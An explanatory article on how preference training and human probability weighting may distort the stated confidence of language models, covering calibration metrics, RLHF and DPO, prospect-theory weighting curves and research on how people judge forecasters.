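# Preference training and human probability weighting in the confidence of language models

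## What do calibration and preference training mean?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It computes a probability for every token that could come next (a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark), picks one, and repeats. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that have had further training, part of it on human judgments about which of several answers is better. People ask them questions that call for a probability, such as how likely a lump is to be benign or how likely a date the model just gave is to be correct. Calibration is how closely these probabilities match how often the claims turn out to be true. If a source is well calibrated, about 80% of the claims it gives a probability of 80% are true.

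When people choose between gambles, they usually act as though small probabilities were larger than they are and near-certainties smaller. A graph of the weight they give each probability against its true value is an inverse S, above the diagonal at the low end and below it at the high end. A model shaped by human judgments might show some of the same pattern.

### Three things called confidence

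Researchers use the word "confidence" for three different numbers. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, measured all three on multiple-choice questions with options A to D. The token probability is the probability that the model assigns internally to the next piece of text, here the letter of an answer. They rescaled the probabilities of the four letters to add up to one and counted the largest as the model's confidence. To measure agreement between samples, they asked the model the same question ten times; if it answered B seven times, its confidence in B was 70%. For the stated probability, they asked the model to write a percentage beside its answer.

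Across 23 open models answering multiple-choice questions, Terranova and colleagues found that token probabilities were the best calibrated of the three measures, followed by agreement between samples and then written percentages. The written percentages tended to be multiples of five, and some were below 25%, even though the most likely of four options must have a probability of at least 25%.

A stated probability can also be a phrase, such as "probably" or "I am fairly sure", which covers a range of probabilities. Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers of seven languages for the lowest and highest confidence that each answer containing such a phrase seemed to convey. English speakers gave ranges that averaged 23 percentage points wide. Japanese speakers read the strongest phrases as conveying less confidence than speakers of the other languages did.

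Token probability depends on the text before the answer, although it may look like the most objective of the three. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) held the answers of five open models fixed and changed only what came before them. The average token score was 0.149 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.732 when the same answer followed the prompt that had asked for a guess and a probability. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and question set, this change of context changed which had the lower calibration error, token scores or stated probabilities. Free-form answers add a difficulty, because "Paris" and "the capital of France" express the same idea but split its probability between them.

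Commercial providers often withhold token probabilities. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that users see only the text, so they act on the probability stated there. Distortions in the stated probability therefore do the most direct harm, and token probabilities give only indirect evidence about them.

### Scoring probabilities

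A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level p, the share of its predictions at that level that are right equals p. This is the usual definition, given by Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Suppose a model answers 200 questions and gives one of three confidence percentages with each answer.

| Stated probability | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
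|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 70 | 70% | 20 points |
| 70% | 60 | 36 | 60% | 10 points |
| 50% | 40 | 20 | 50% | 0 points |

The model is overconfident in the top two rows and calibrated in the bottom one. Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, with each group counting in proportion to its size:

ECE = Σ (n/N) × |share right − stated probability|

n is the number of answers in a group and N is the number overall. The table gives 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.13, an average gap of 13 points. Real models give more than three different percentages, so researchers first sort the answers into bins, often ten of equal width. The result depends somewhat on the choice of bins.

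The Brier score does without groups. It codes each outcome y as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and averages the squared distance from the stated probability p:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

In the 90% row, each of the 70 right answers contributes 0.1² = 0.01 and each of the 30 wrong ones contributes 0.9² = 0.81, for a total of 25. The other rows add 15 and 10, bringing the sum to 50. Dividing by the 200 answers gives a score of 0.25. A model that wrote 50% beside every answer would have scored the same, so the extra confidence in the upper rows did not improve the score.

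Brier proposed the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) while at the US Weather Bureau. He wanted a rule that gave forecasters no reason to report a probability other than the one they believed. His version counts "rain" and "no rain" separately, so it runs from 0 to 2, twice the modern range. If an event has a true chance of 70%, a forecaster who says 70% can expect a score of 0.21 on the modern scale, where lower is better. Saying 90% raises the expected score to 0.25, and saying 100% raises it to 0.30. Brier remarked that forecasters who write down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them are "fooling nobody but" themselves.

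ECE lacks this property. If the model in the table had written 63%, its overall accuracy, beside all 200 answers, its ECE would have been zero, even though its confidence would no longer separate its better answers from its worse ones. Its Brier score would have been 0.233. If it had instead written 70%, 60% and 50% in the three rows, its ECE would also have been zero, but its Brier score would have been slightly better, at 0.227, because those confidences do separate the answers.

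Neither measure distinguishes overconfidence from underconfidence. ECE uses the absolute size of each gap between confidence and accuracy, so a group of answers at 50% confidence with 70% right adds as much as a group of the same size at 90% confidence with 70% right. A third common measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It depends only on the order of the answers, so any distortion that preserves the order doesn't change it. Finding out whether a model's probabilities are too high or too low requires the table itself or a graph of it, called a reliability diagram.

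Developers rarely publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The report on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, did include them. Much of the evidence on this subject therefore comes from open models that outsiders can test and from older commercial models.

### Log-odds

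Raising a probability from 90% to 99% adds only nine percentage points, but it cuts the chance of error from one in ten to one in a hundred. Log-odds reflect such changes near the ends of the scale better than percentages do. The odds of a probability p are p/(1−p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has 2.20 and 99% has 4.60, so the step from 90% to 99% is a little larger in log-odds than the step from 50% to 90%. Probabilities below 50% mirror those above it, so 10% has log-odds of −2.20. Log-odds approach infinity as p approaches 100%, and minus infinity as p approaches 0%.

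Neural networks already use the log-odds scale. In a yes-or-no task, as Guo and colleagues describe it, the network produces a raw number called a logit, and a fixed function turns it into a probability. The logit is the log-odds of that probability.

### Where human taste enters training

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text and becomes a base model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a handbook on the later stages of training, says that a base model continues the user's text instead of answering it. Given a question, it may well produce more questions. Nobody rates the model's output during pretraining, but the text it learns from contains many examples of people discussing how likely things are.

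Supervised fine-tuning comes next. The developer shows the model instructions together with good responses, and the model learns to imitate the responses. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for this stage of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). A team of 40 contractors wrote the example responses. Human taste already affects how the model expresses confidence at this stage, because whoever writes an example decides whether to include a word like "probably".

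In preference training the model learns from judgments of answers. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang and colleagues had their contractors rank several answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts, and trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings. The reward model gives every answer a score r, and the usual assumption ties scores to choices through log-odds:

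log-odds that a rater prefers A to B = r(A) − r(B)

A lead of 2.20 thus means that raters would pick A nine times in ten. The assistant then writes answers, and training shifts it toward those that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this instils the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)".

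Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of pairs but no separate reward model, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains. It adjusts the assistant directly to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The method in *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) does not require pairs, only a label of good or bad for each answer.

The K and T in KTO stand for Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people choose under risk. The theory covers how people value gains and losses, and how they weight probabilities unevenly, following an inverse-S curve. Despite the name, Ethayarajh and colleagues used only the first part in KTO. They left out the probability weighting, reasoning that people never see a model's full distribution of possible outputs. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) later added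 the inverse-S curve to training, where it distorts the probabilities of the model's own tokens. Neither method is designed to distort the percentages that a model writes in a sentence.

Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning on checkable answers, where a program decides whether an attempt succeeded. To train Olmo 3, a fully open family of models, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025, *Olmo 3*) gave a mathematical answer a reward of 1 if it matched the reference and 0 if it did not, and ran code against test cases. Human taste has little influence on these rewards beyond the choice of problems. It can still enter the training indirectly, because another language model graded ordinary chat for quality in the same stage.

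Preference data does not always come from people. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues took the preferred answer in each pair from a large model and the rejected one from a much smaller model of the same family. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compared this method with labels from a GPT-4o judge and found roughly equal results on most tests. It also cites an estimate that GPT-4 agrees with human annotators about 65% of the time. Human raters influence a model trained with DPO on pairs like these only indirectly, if at all, so a change in its probabilities is weak evidence about human influence.

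The order of the stages varies too. Among the open models in *Represented but misread* (2026), OLMo 2 went through fine-tuning, DPO and then reinforcement learning on checkable answers, while Apertus 1.5 went through reinforcement learning before DPO. Both developers released a copy of the model after each stage, so outsiders can measure how calibration changed. Commercial developers disclose less. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data used during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI says it used material from users, human trainers and researchers for GPT-5.5, but neither disclosure shows how each stage affected the finished model.

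### Two opposite distortions

Does training on human preferences bend the probabilities that models state, and if so, which way? A model that copied the inverse-S curve would pull its stated probabilities toward the middle, which is compression. A model that learned to please people who like definite answers would push them toward 0 and 1, which is extremisation. Both fit one simple formula:

log-odds of the stated probability = s × log-odds of the undistorted probability

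The constant s is the log-odds slope, and a slope of 1 means no distortion. Start from a sound 90%, with log-odds of 2.20. A slope of ½ halves that to 1.10, and the model says 75%. A slope of 2 doubles it to 4.39, and the model says 98.8%. At the other end of the scale, a sound 10% becomes 25% under compression and 1.2% under extremisation. (Human curves need a second constant as well, because they do not turn exactly at 50%.)

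The imaginary model in the table extremises. Its stated log-odds are 2.1 times what its results justify in the 70% row and 2.6 times in the 90% row. But all its probabilities are 50% or more, and in that range a model that inflated every probability, including low ones, could look much the same. Only items with low probabilities can distinguish the two kinds of model.

A model that overstates near-certainties, saying 99% where 90% would be right, makes the opposite error from the one the inverse-S curve describes. The two errors are easy to confuse, partly because Liu and colleagues write that people overestimate the chance of "extreme" outcomes. By this they mean very good or very bad outcomes, such as a jackpot, which tend to be rare. Someone who treats a 1% chance of a jackpot as 5% has moved the probability away from zero, toward the middle. By the same curve, people give a 99% chance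 less weight than it deserves.

The same person could push a model in both directions. Someone who feels that 99% falls well short of certainty may, for that reason, prefer an adviser who claims to be certain. If both influences reached one model, they might cancel, since a slope of ½ followed by a slope of 2 gives a slope of 1. The model would then be well calibrated, and neither influence would show in its calibration.

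## How do people weight probabilities?

The inverse-S curve comes from experiments with money. Researchers offer people gambles with known chances, record which ones they accept, and infer the weights that would explain the choices. Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect theory*, called these numbers decision weights and described the pattern only in general terms. They suggested that the extra weight on low probabilities may help explain why both insurance and gambling attract people.

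### From choices to a curve

Thirteen years later, *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) gave a formula. Tversky and Kahneman recruited 25 graduate students with no special training in decision theory. A computer showed each student a gamble, such as a 25% chance of $150 and otherwise $50, and the student chose between the gamble and each of seven sure amounts. A second set of seven sure amounts narrowed the range. Tversky and Kahneman took the gamble's cash equivalent to be the midpoint between the lowest amount the student accepted and the highest amount they rejected. No money depended on the answers, but the paper cites experiments with real payoffs that gave much the same results.

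The median student valued a 1% chance of winning $200 at $10, although it is worth $2 on average, and a 99% chance at $188, although it is worth $198. The median student would have paid up to $23 to avoid a 10% chance of losing $200, where the average loss is $20, but only up to $155 to avoid a 90% chance, where the average loss is $180. People thus sought risk when a gain was unlikely or a loss was likely, and avoided it when a gain was likely or a loss was unlikely. All four parts of this pattern appeared in 22 of the 25 students.

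Cash equivalents mix a person's feelings about money with the same person's feelings about chance. Tversky and Kahneman separated the two by assuming that the subjective value of a gain grows as a power of the amount, with a median exponent of 0.88. The median student valued a 50% chance of $200 at $76, so the weight on 50% was about (76/200)^0.88 = 0.43. To describe the weights at all probabilities, they fitted this curve:

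w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1−p)^γ)^(1/γ)

When γ = 1, the weight equals the probability, and lower values of γ bend the curve more. The median γ was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. At γ = 0.61, a probability of 10% gets a weight of 19% (0.245 / 1.318).

Tversky and Kahneman attributed this pattern to diminishing sensitivity. In their account, people judge a probability by its distance from impossibility and certainty, and a given change matters less the farther it is from either. On the curve for gains, a rise from 0% to 10% adds 19 points of weight and a rise from 90% to 100% adds 29, but a rise from 30% to 40% adds only 5.

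In gambles with several prizes, the weight of a prize also depends on its rank, because the 1992 theory applies the curve to the chance of winning at least a given amount. One gamble from Liu and colleagues offers a 60% chance of winning $50, a 20% chance of winning $100, and a 20% chance of losing $100. The chance of winning at least $100 is 20%, which gets a weight of 26%. The chance of winning at least $50 is 80%, which gets a weight of 61%. The $50 prize receives the difference, 35%, although its probability is 60%. Applying the curve to each probability separately would give a different answer, so the curve most directly describes the distortion of single probabilities when there are only two outcomes.

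### Other curves and other people

Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*, started from a pattern of choice instead of a curve. Someone who prefers a sure $100,000 to a coin toss for $300,000 may also prefer a one-in-a-million ticket for $300,000 to a two-in-a-million ticket for $100,000. In both cases the smaller prize is twice as likely as the larger one, but halving a certainty feels like a real loss and halving a tiny chance does not. From a few assumptions about such choices Prelec derived

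w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α)

With α = 0.65, Prelec's function gives one chance in a million a weight of 0.40% and two chances in a million a weight of 0.48%, so doubling the chance increases its weight by only a fifth. The curve always crosses the diagonal at 1/e, or about 37%. Prelec checked this against earlier estimates, which put the crossing between 30% and 39%.

Richard Gonzalez and George Wu used a third formula in *On the Shape of the Probability Weighting Function* (1999), with one constant for the bend and another for the height:

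w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1−p)^γ)

For the median answers of their ten participants, γ was 0.44 and δ was 0.77. The table shows the weights that the three formulas give.

| Probability | Tversky and Kahneman, gains | Tversky and Kahneman, losses | Prelec, α = 0.65 | Gonzalez and Wu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 6.7% | 9.3% |
| 10% | 19% | 17% | 18% | 23% |
| 50% | 42% | 45% | 45% | 44% |
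| 90% | 71% | 77% | 79% | 67% |
| 99% | 91% | 95% | 95% | 85% |

The top and bottom rows are the least reliable. Tversky and Kahneman considered their formula a good approximation only between 5% and 95%, and noted that people either greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them entirely. In *Probability Weighting Functions*, al-Nowaihi and Dhami (2010) say that a theory of risk must explain, among other basic facts, that people ignore very small probabilities and treat extremely large ones as certain. For example, someone who boards a plane without considering the risk of a crash gives that risk a weight of zero. Human choices can therefore show extremisation at the far ends of the scale.

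The choices that inspired the theory have held up in a sample much larger than 25 students. Ruggeri and Alí (2020) and an international team asked 4,098 people in 19 countries the questions from 1979, changing little except the currencies. In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, they report that the results replicated for 94% of the questions, with some effects weaker than in the original. Of the 13 comparisons that Kahneman and Tversky used to test the theory, 12 replicated. Because participants chose between pairs of options, the results confirm the direction of effects such as the overweighting of small probabilities, but provide little evidence about the exact shape of a curve.

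*Meta-Analysis of Prospect Theory Parameters*, by Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, pooled 812 estimates from 166 papers and found that, on average, people show diminishing sensitivity to probabilities, as prospect theory predicts. However, the estimates varied enormously between studies, and most of that variation remained unexplained. They also depended systematically on how people were asked, which should not happen if each person has one fixed weighting curve. People's answers also vary over time. When Tversky and Kahneman repeated some gambles in a later session, the correlation between people's first and second cash equivalents averaged only 0.55.

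So no single value of γ describes everyone. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) uses 0.71, an earlier survey's estimate for people in the United States. The paper also notes that the 1992 formula stops making sense when γ falls below about 0.28, because a higher probability can then receive a lower weight.

### The log-odds line

The formula of Gonzalez and Wu becomes a straight line on the log-odds scale. Dividing w by 1−w gives δ × (p/(1−p))^γ, and taking logarithms gives

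log-odds of w = γ × log-odds of p + c, where c = ln δ

Here γ is the log-odds slope, and c raises or lowers the whole curve. *Dissecting Bayes*, a study of how people estimate probabilities from samples, writes c as (1−γ) × log-odds of p₀, where p₀ is the one probability that the line leaves unchanged. With the medians of Gonzalez and Wu, p₀ is 39%, so human weights shrink toward that point rather than toward 50%. For example, a chance of 45% gets a weight of about 41%, which is farther from 50%.

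The γ in the 1992 formula is a different quantity with the same letter. That formula gives a slightly bent line on the log-odds scale. Between 10% and 90%, its average slope is about 0.54 for gains and 0.64 for losses, and Prelec's curve with α = 0.65 has an average slope of about 0.65. The 1992 estimate of γ for gains is 0.61 and Gonzalez and Wu's is 0.44, but their average slopes are closer, at 0.54 and 0.44.

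Engineers use the same line to correct the probabilities of neural networks. In temperature scaling, they divide all of a network's logits by a constant T before turning them into probabilities. When there are two outcomes, the log-odds are the difference between the two logits, so this multiplies the log-odds by a slope of 1/T. A T above 1 moves probabilities towards 0.5, and a T below 1 moves them towards 0 or 1. Platt scaling also adds an intercept, because it fits a logistic regression to the network's score. If that score is the log-odds, the result is a line with the same two constants as the formula of Gonzalez and Wu.

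This puts people, models and corrections on one scale. A person whose choices have a slope of 0.54 acts, apart from the shift c, like a well-calibrated network whose logits have been divided by 1.85. A temperature of 0.54 would undo that distortion, whereas an ordinary overconfident network needs a temperature above 1.

The match is only partial when there are more than two outcomes. Suppose a network gives three answers probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%. A temperature of 2 halves the log-odds between any two answers, but it lowers the first answer's probability to 59%, while a slope of ½ would lower it to 67%. The first answer's log-odds against the other two combined fall to a quarter of their original value. Slopes measured on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions can therefore differ even at the same temperature.

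### A weight is not a belief

The students in the 1992 experiment saw the probabilities on the screen. Someone who values a 1% chance of $200 at $10 may know that the chance is 1% and say so when asked. Kahneman and Tversky warned in 1979 against treating decision weights, which describe how strongly a probability affects a choice, as degrees of belief. In their coin-toss example, a person can agree that heads and tails are equally likely, and be equally happy to bet on either, while giving the chance of winning a weight below one half. Hope, dread and the fear of missing a near-certain prize can change the weight without changing the person's estimate of the probability.

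Work on AI sometimes treats probability weights as perceived probabilities. Nizri and colleagues use the weighting curve to describe perception, so that people who read "90%" might perceive a chance of 80%. Liu and colleagues likewise call the weights a subjective probability distribution. They explicitly assume that the same curve applies to money and to a language model's outputs, because nobody can measure the perceived probabilities of so many possible outputs.

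A stated probability, such as "90%" in a model's answer, expresses a belief. People who underweight a 90% chance when they gamble still call it 90%. Similarly, a model could copy human choices between gambles perfectly and have no reason to state a compressed probability, so the gambling evidence alone gives only weak grounds for expecting one.

Judgments of frequency are a better guide, because people in those tasks have to estimate the number themselves. In *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty Underlies the Distortion*, 22 people watched a sequence of displays that could stop at any moment, then reported the relative frequency of one kind of item in the last display. Most overestimated small shares and underestimated large ones, and a few did the opposite. In *Dissecting Bayes*, participants saw a sample of 5 or 30 points and estimated the probability of a point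 landing between two marked lines. They systematically overestimated it when the true probability was small or medium.

The resemblance to the gambling curve may have a common cause. *The bounded rationality of probability distortion* proposes that people represent both stated probabilities and observed frequencies on an internal log-odds scale with a limited range. Fitting a wide span of log-odds into that range moves the extremes toward the middle.

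These distortions are errors of belief, so they could pass into text whenever people write down estimates. But judging a brief display is very different from judging whether a date is correct. Hang Zhang and Laurence Maloney, who proposed the log-odds line as a general description in 2012, collected results from many tasks. They found both the inverse S and its mirror image in judgments of frequency and of confidence. A model that copied human confidence could therefore have a slope above or below 1, depending on the task.

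### Chances learned from experience

In the gambles described so far, people read the chances as numbers, but in daily life they mostly learn them by seeing what happens. Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev compared the two situations in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004). One group read descriptions of the gambles. The other group pressed buttons on a screen to draw sample payoffs, as often as they liked, before making one choice that counted. When offered a 10% chance of 32 or a sure 3, 48% of those who read the description took the gamble, compared with 20% of those who had sampled it. The second group acted as though the rare win deserved less weight than its probability, the opposite of the overweighting in the inverse-S curve. Psychologists call this difference between the groups the description–experience gap.

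Small samples explain part of the tendency to underweight rare events. A person who draws seven times from a gamble with a 10% chance of winning has a 48% chance of never seeing a win, and someone who has seen none can reasonably think the win rarer than it is. In that case the person correctly weights an observed frequency that differs from the true probability. Christoph Ungemach, Nick Chater and Neil Stewart (2009) removed this sampling error by ensuring that people saw each outcome exactly as often as its probability implied. The underweighting became weaker but did not disappear.

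The shape of one person's curve can change with the task. Shih-Wei Wu, Mauricio Delgado and Laurence Maloney (2009) had people choose between ordinary gambles, and between targets they had to hit to win, using a quick hand movement they had practised. The ordinary gambles produced the usual inverse S, but the choices between targets tended toward the opposite curve, with too little weight on small chances and too much on large ones. Anyone who claims that a model has inherited "the human curve" therefore has to specify the task.

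### Noise and complexity

The reason the curve bends also affects what a model could inherit. A taste for long shots would affect people's choices but not their estimates of probability, while an imprecise sense of chance would distort both. Many recent explanations are of the second kind, in which a person forms a noisy impression of a probability and combines it with a prior expectation of what probabilities are usually like.

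In the simplest version, both the noise and the prior expectation follow bell curves on the log-odds scale. The best estimate is then a weighted average of the impression and the centre of the prior, and the log-odds slope is

γ = prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance)

The slope is 1 without noise and ½ when the noise is as large as the spread of the prior. In this case, compression is a sensible response to poor information. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function in Human Representation* (2025) lets the precision of the impression vary along the scale. Under its model, the observed shape of the curve implies that people devote the most mental resources to probabilities near 0 and 1 and the least to those in the middle.

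Such an account predicts that the slope will fall when people are less sure of themselves. Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber tested this in *Cognitive Uncertainty* (2023) by asking people to value gambles and say how certain they were that their answers reflected what the gambles were worth to them. The less certain people were, the flatter their weighting curves were. Enke and Graeber found the same link when people estimated probabilities from evidence and when they forecast economic variables, so in this study the compression appeared in stated beliefs as well as choices. The account would also help explain why estimates of γ vary so much, since noise depends on the person and the task. Imai and colleagues consider such cognitive explanations a promising way to understand the variation they could not account for.

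Noise can also create the appearance of a curve when researchers ask people to value gambles. A careless answer about a 1% chance of $200 can be too high by almost $200, but too low by only $2. Random mistakes therefore raise the average value of long shots and, for the same reason, lower the average value of near-certainties. Taking medians, as Tversky and Kahneman did, reduces this effect but may not remove it. *Unusual Estimates of Probability Weighting Functions* (2023) uses choices between two options instead of valuations. It assumes no particular formula for the curve, although it needs assumptions about how randomness enters choice. The resulting curves contradict the usual inverse S, whose crossing point is well inside the scale. This is a serious challenge to the standard curve. The number of studies supporting that curve may make the question look more settled than it is, because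 so many of them rely on valuations.

In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (2024), Ryan Oprea removed the risk from the gambles. In an ordinary gamble, the experimenter opens one of 100 boxes at random and pays out its contents. In Oprea's "mirror" of the gamble, the experimenter pays the average of all 100 boxes, so the participant has to do some arithmetic but faces no uncertainty. People overvalued and undervalued the mirrors in much the same way as the gambles. Oprea concluded that this pattern comes more from the difficulty of working out what an option is worth than from any attitude to risk.

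Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu disputed this in a 2025 comment. They pointed out that most of Oprea's participants had made mistakes on the comprehension questions. Participants who made no mistakes valued the mirrors close to their true worth and still showed the usual pattern for the gambles. If they are right, many people mistook the mirrors for gambles, and attitudes to risk remain part of the explanation.

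## Which stated probabilities do people and reward models prefer?

A weighting curve describes how people act on a probability they are given, but preference training uses their judgments of the answer that contains it. Psychologists were studying how people judge forecasters and advisers long before chatbots were trained on ratings.

### How people judge forecasters

Gideon Keren and Karl Halvor Teigen's 2001 paper *Why is p = .90 better than p = .70?* argues that ordinary users of forecasts prefer definite predictions, which come close to settling whether something will happen. This preference is reasonable because a forecaster who says 90% and is right nine times in ten knows more than one who says 70% and is right seven times in ten. But a listener can't tell from a single forecast whether the forecaster's confidence is warranted, so the same preference also favours a forecaster who says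 90% when only 70% is justified.

*Predicting the weather or the economy?* (2015), a summary from the American Marketing Association, describes eight studies by Rajesh Bagchi and Elise Chandon Ince. Participants read forecasts about topics such as basketball games, share prices and whether a book would find a publisher. Some forecasts gave the event a 70% chance and others gave it 30%. Participants judged the 70% forecasts to be more accurate, and thought the forecasters who made them were more confident and trustworthy and had done more research.

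This result doesn't necessarily support Keren and Teigen, because 70% and 30% are equally far from 50%. In a game without draws, a forecaster who gives team A a 30% chance also gives team B a 70% chance, and so is just as definite as one who gives team A 70%. Bagchi and Ince suggest that people think about the event the forecast names and neglect its opposite. Their finding therefore shows a preference for high numbers, but not necessarily for extreme ones. A model that learned this preference would raise all its stated probabilities, moving 90% toward certainty but 10% toward the middle. This would change the intercept of the log-odds line and could leave its slope at 1.

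Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, separated an adviser's manner from the content of the advice. Across 11 studies, 4,806 people forecast an uncertain event after receiving advice, and either rated the advice or chose between two advisers. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) describes the sports versions, where the advice came from betting markets. Some advisers simply said that the Chicago Cubs would win, while others began with "I am not sure, but I think". To vary the content, Gaertig and Simmons had some advisers give the Cubs a 57% chance or call them "more likely" to win, instead of predicting a win. For a basketball game, an adviser might predict a total of 197 to 217 points.

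Advisers who said they were not sure got worse ratings, as earlier research would predict. Those who gave a probability or a range were rated at least as highly as those who made predictions without expressing uncertainty. When people had to choose between two advisers, most leaned toward the one whose advice was uncertain. The exception was "probably", which people disliked when an otherwise confident adviser used it. In later experiments, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) added confidence intervals to numerical forecasts. In all but one of those studies, people were more willing to replace their own forecast with the adviser's when the adviser included an interval, though the difference was not always statistically significant.

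These findings fit together if listeners are looking for signs of competence. Someone who opens with "I am not sure" seems not to know, and someone who flatly predicts the result of a baseball game claims knowledge that nobody has. Someone who says 57% seems to have calculated something. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022) reviews similar evidence that people associate numbers with measurement and expertise, but that speakers who are more precise than their subject allows can lose credibility. The 2018 studies don't contradict Keren and Teigen, because a person can prefer 57% to a flat prediction and also prefer 90% to 70%. If raters of chatbot answers behave like these listeners, they will penalize "I'm not sure, but" and not "about 60%".

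Speakers can seem less confident when they say they are certain. In *Do claims about certainty make estimates less certain?*, Teigen and Juanchich compared plain statements with statements marked as certain, in nine studies with 2,784 participants. In the first study's scenario, Alfred says that one town is 50 miles away, and Bruno says he is certain that another is 50 miles away. A majority of 58% thought Alfred was more confident. In the later studies, too, people often found statements marked as certain less trustworthy than plain ones. Teigen and Juanchich suggest that speakers don't usually vouch for a fact unless somebody might dispute it, so vouching for it raises doubts. A model that learned to please such listeners would drop its qualifiers without adding "certainly", so a researcher who counted only confident words in its answers would miss the change.

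Learning the outcome can change people's opinion of a forecast. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, asked 258 people to imagine that they had acted on a financial adviser's forecast about a share. The adviser had called a large rise "likely" or "unlikely", or had put its chance at about 70% or about 20%. Participants then read what the share had done and answered questions about the adviser's accuracy, the credit or blame the adviser deserved, and trust. On a credibility scale combining these answers, advisers averaged 6.97 when the outcome they had forecast as more likely happened and 3.92 when it did not. Advisers who had given the rise a high probability were not rated significantly more credible overall than those who had given it a low one.

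In the same experiment, an adviser who said "about a 20% chance" lost less credibility than one who said "unlikely" when the share rose after all, and gained less when it fell. Most raters in preference training never see how a forecast turns out, though. They can look up a date while labelling, but they cannot check a forecast about next year, so the earlier experiments are closer to their situation.

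People who are being tactful may understate the probability of bad news. Teigen describes doctors who call a tumour "possibly" malignant when they think it probably is, and who say "probably" only when they are quite certain. Patients often see through the understatement. A model that learned from such statements, or from raters who reward tact, might do the same. A researcher who tested only high probabilities of unpleasant events would see what looks like compression, but it would have nothing to do with how people weight gambles. Teigen also notes that speakers tend to prefer words and listeners numbers, a preference that weakens when the probability is itself poorly known.

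### The wish to be exactly right

People who ask for a single figure, such as tomorrow's highest temperature, also seem to care more about whether the prediction is exactly right than about how far off it is. In *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, Dietvorst (2025) reports 16 studies of such predictions, which are point estimates rather than probabilities. Dietvorst proposes that each further unit of error bothers people less than the one before. An error of one degree would feel clearly worse than no error, but an error of 21 degrees would feel much the same as an error of 20.

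The best prediction depends on how errors are scored. Dietvorst gives the example of a random number generator that produces whole numbers from 0 to 5, with the higher numbers more common. Someone who wants to minimize squared error should predict the mean, 3.2, and someone who wants to minimize absolute error should predict the median, 4. Someone who only wants the best chance of being exactly right should predict the most common number, 5, even though this prediction will be off by 5 when the generator produces a 0.

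Participants behaved most like the last of these people. They tended to predict the most likely outcome and avoided impossible values, such as 3.2 in the example. They also preferred statistical models built to treat errors in the same way, and in some of the studies these preferences affected their decisions even when money was at stake. One possible reason Dietvorst mentions is that people may remember a past prediction only as right, almost right or wrong, and forget how wrong it was.

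The listeners in the 2018 advice studies were content with 57%, which suggests that they did not treat a probability as a failed attempt to name the outcome. If they had wanted every prediction to be a possible outcome, they should have wanted forecasters to say 0% or 100%, because a yes-or-no event can only turn out as 0 or 1. Whether raters treat a probability as a failed attempt to name the outcome depends on how heavily they penalise a confident mistake compared with a cautious one, which Dietvorst's studies did not measure.

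### Forecasts adjusted for the listener

If listeners distort the probabilities they hear, a forecaster could distort them the opposite way first. Nizri and colleagues tested this idea. For a well-calibrated probability p, they wanted to report the number x whose weight is p, so that w(x) = p. A listener whose choices follow the 1992 formula would then act as though the probability were p. They set γ at 0.71 and, because the formula has no simple inverse, used an approximation:

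x ≈ p^(1/γ) / (p^(1/γ) + (1−p)^(1/γ))^(1/γ)

The table compares the approximation with the exact inverse.

| Calibrated probability | Exact inverse | Approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 30% | 26% | 26% |
| 50% | 56% | 56% |
| 80% | 91% | 94% |
| 90% | 97% | 99.8% |
| 95% | 99% | 100.7% |

Between 10% and 90%, the exact inverse has an average log-odds slope of about 1.5, so the listener hears a more extreme forecast, shifted slightly upward. Nizri and colleagues report that their approximation is off by less than one percentage point on average, but it fails at high probabilities, turning 95% into an impossible value.

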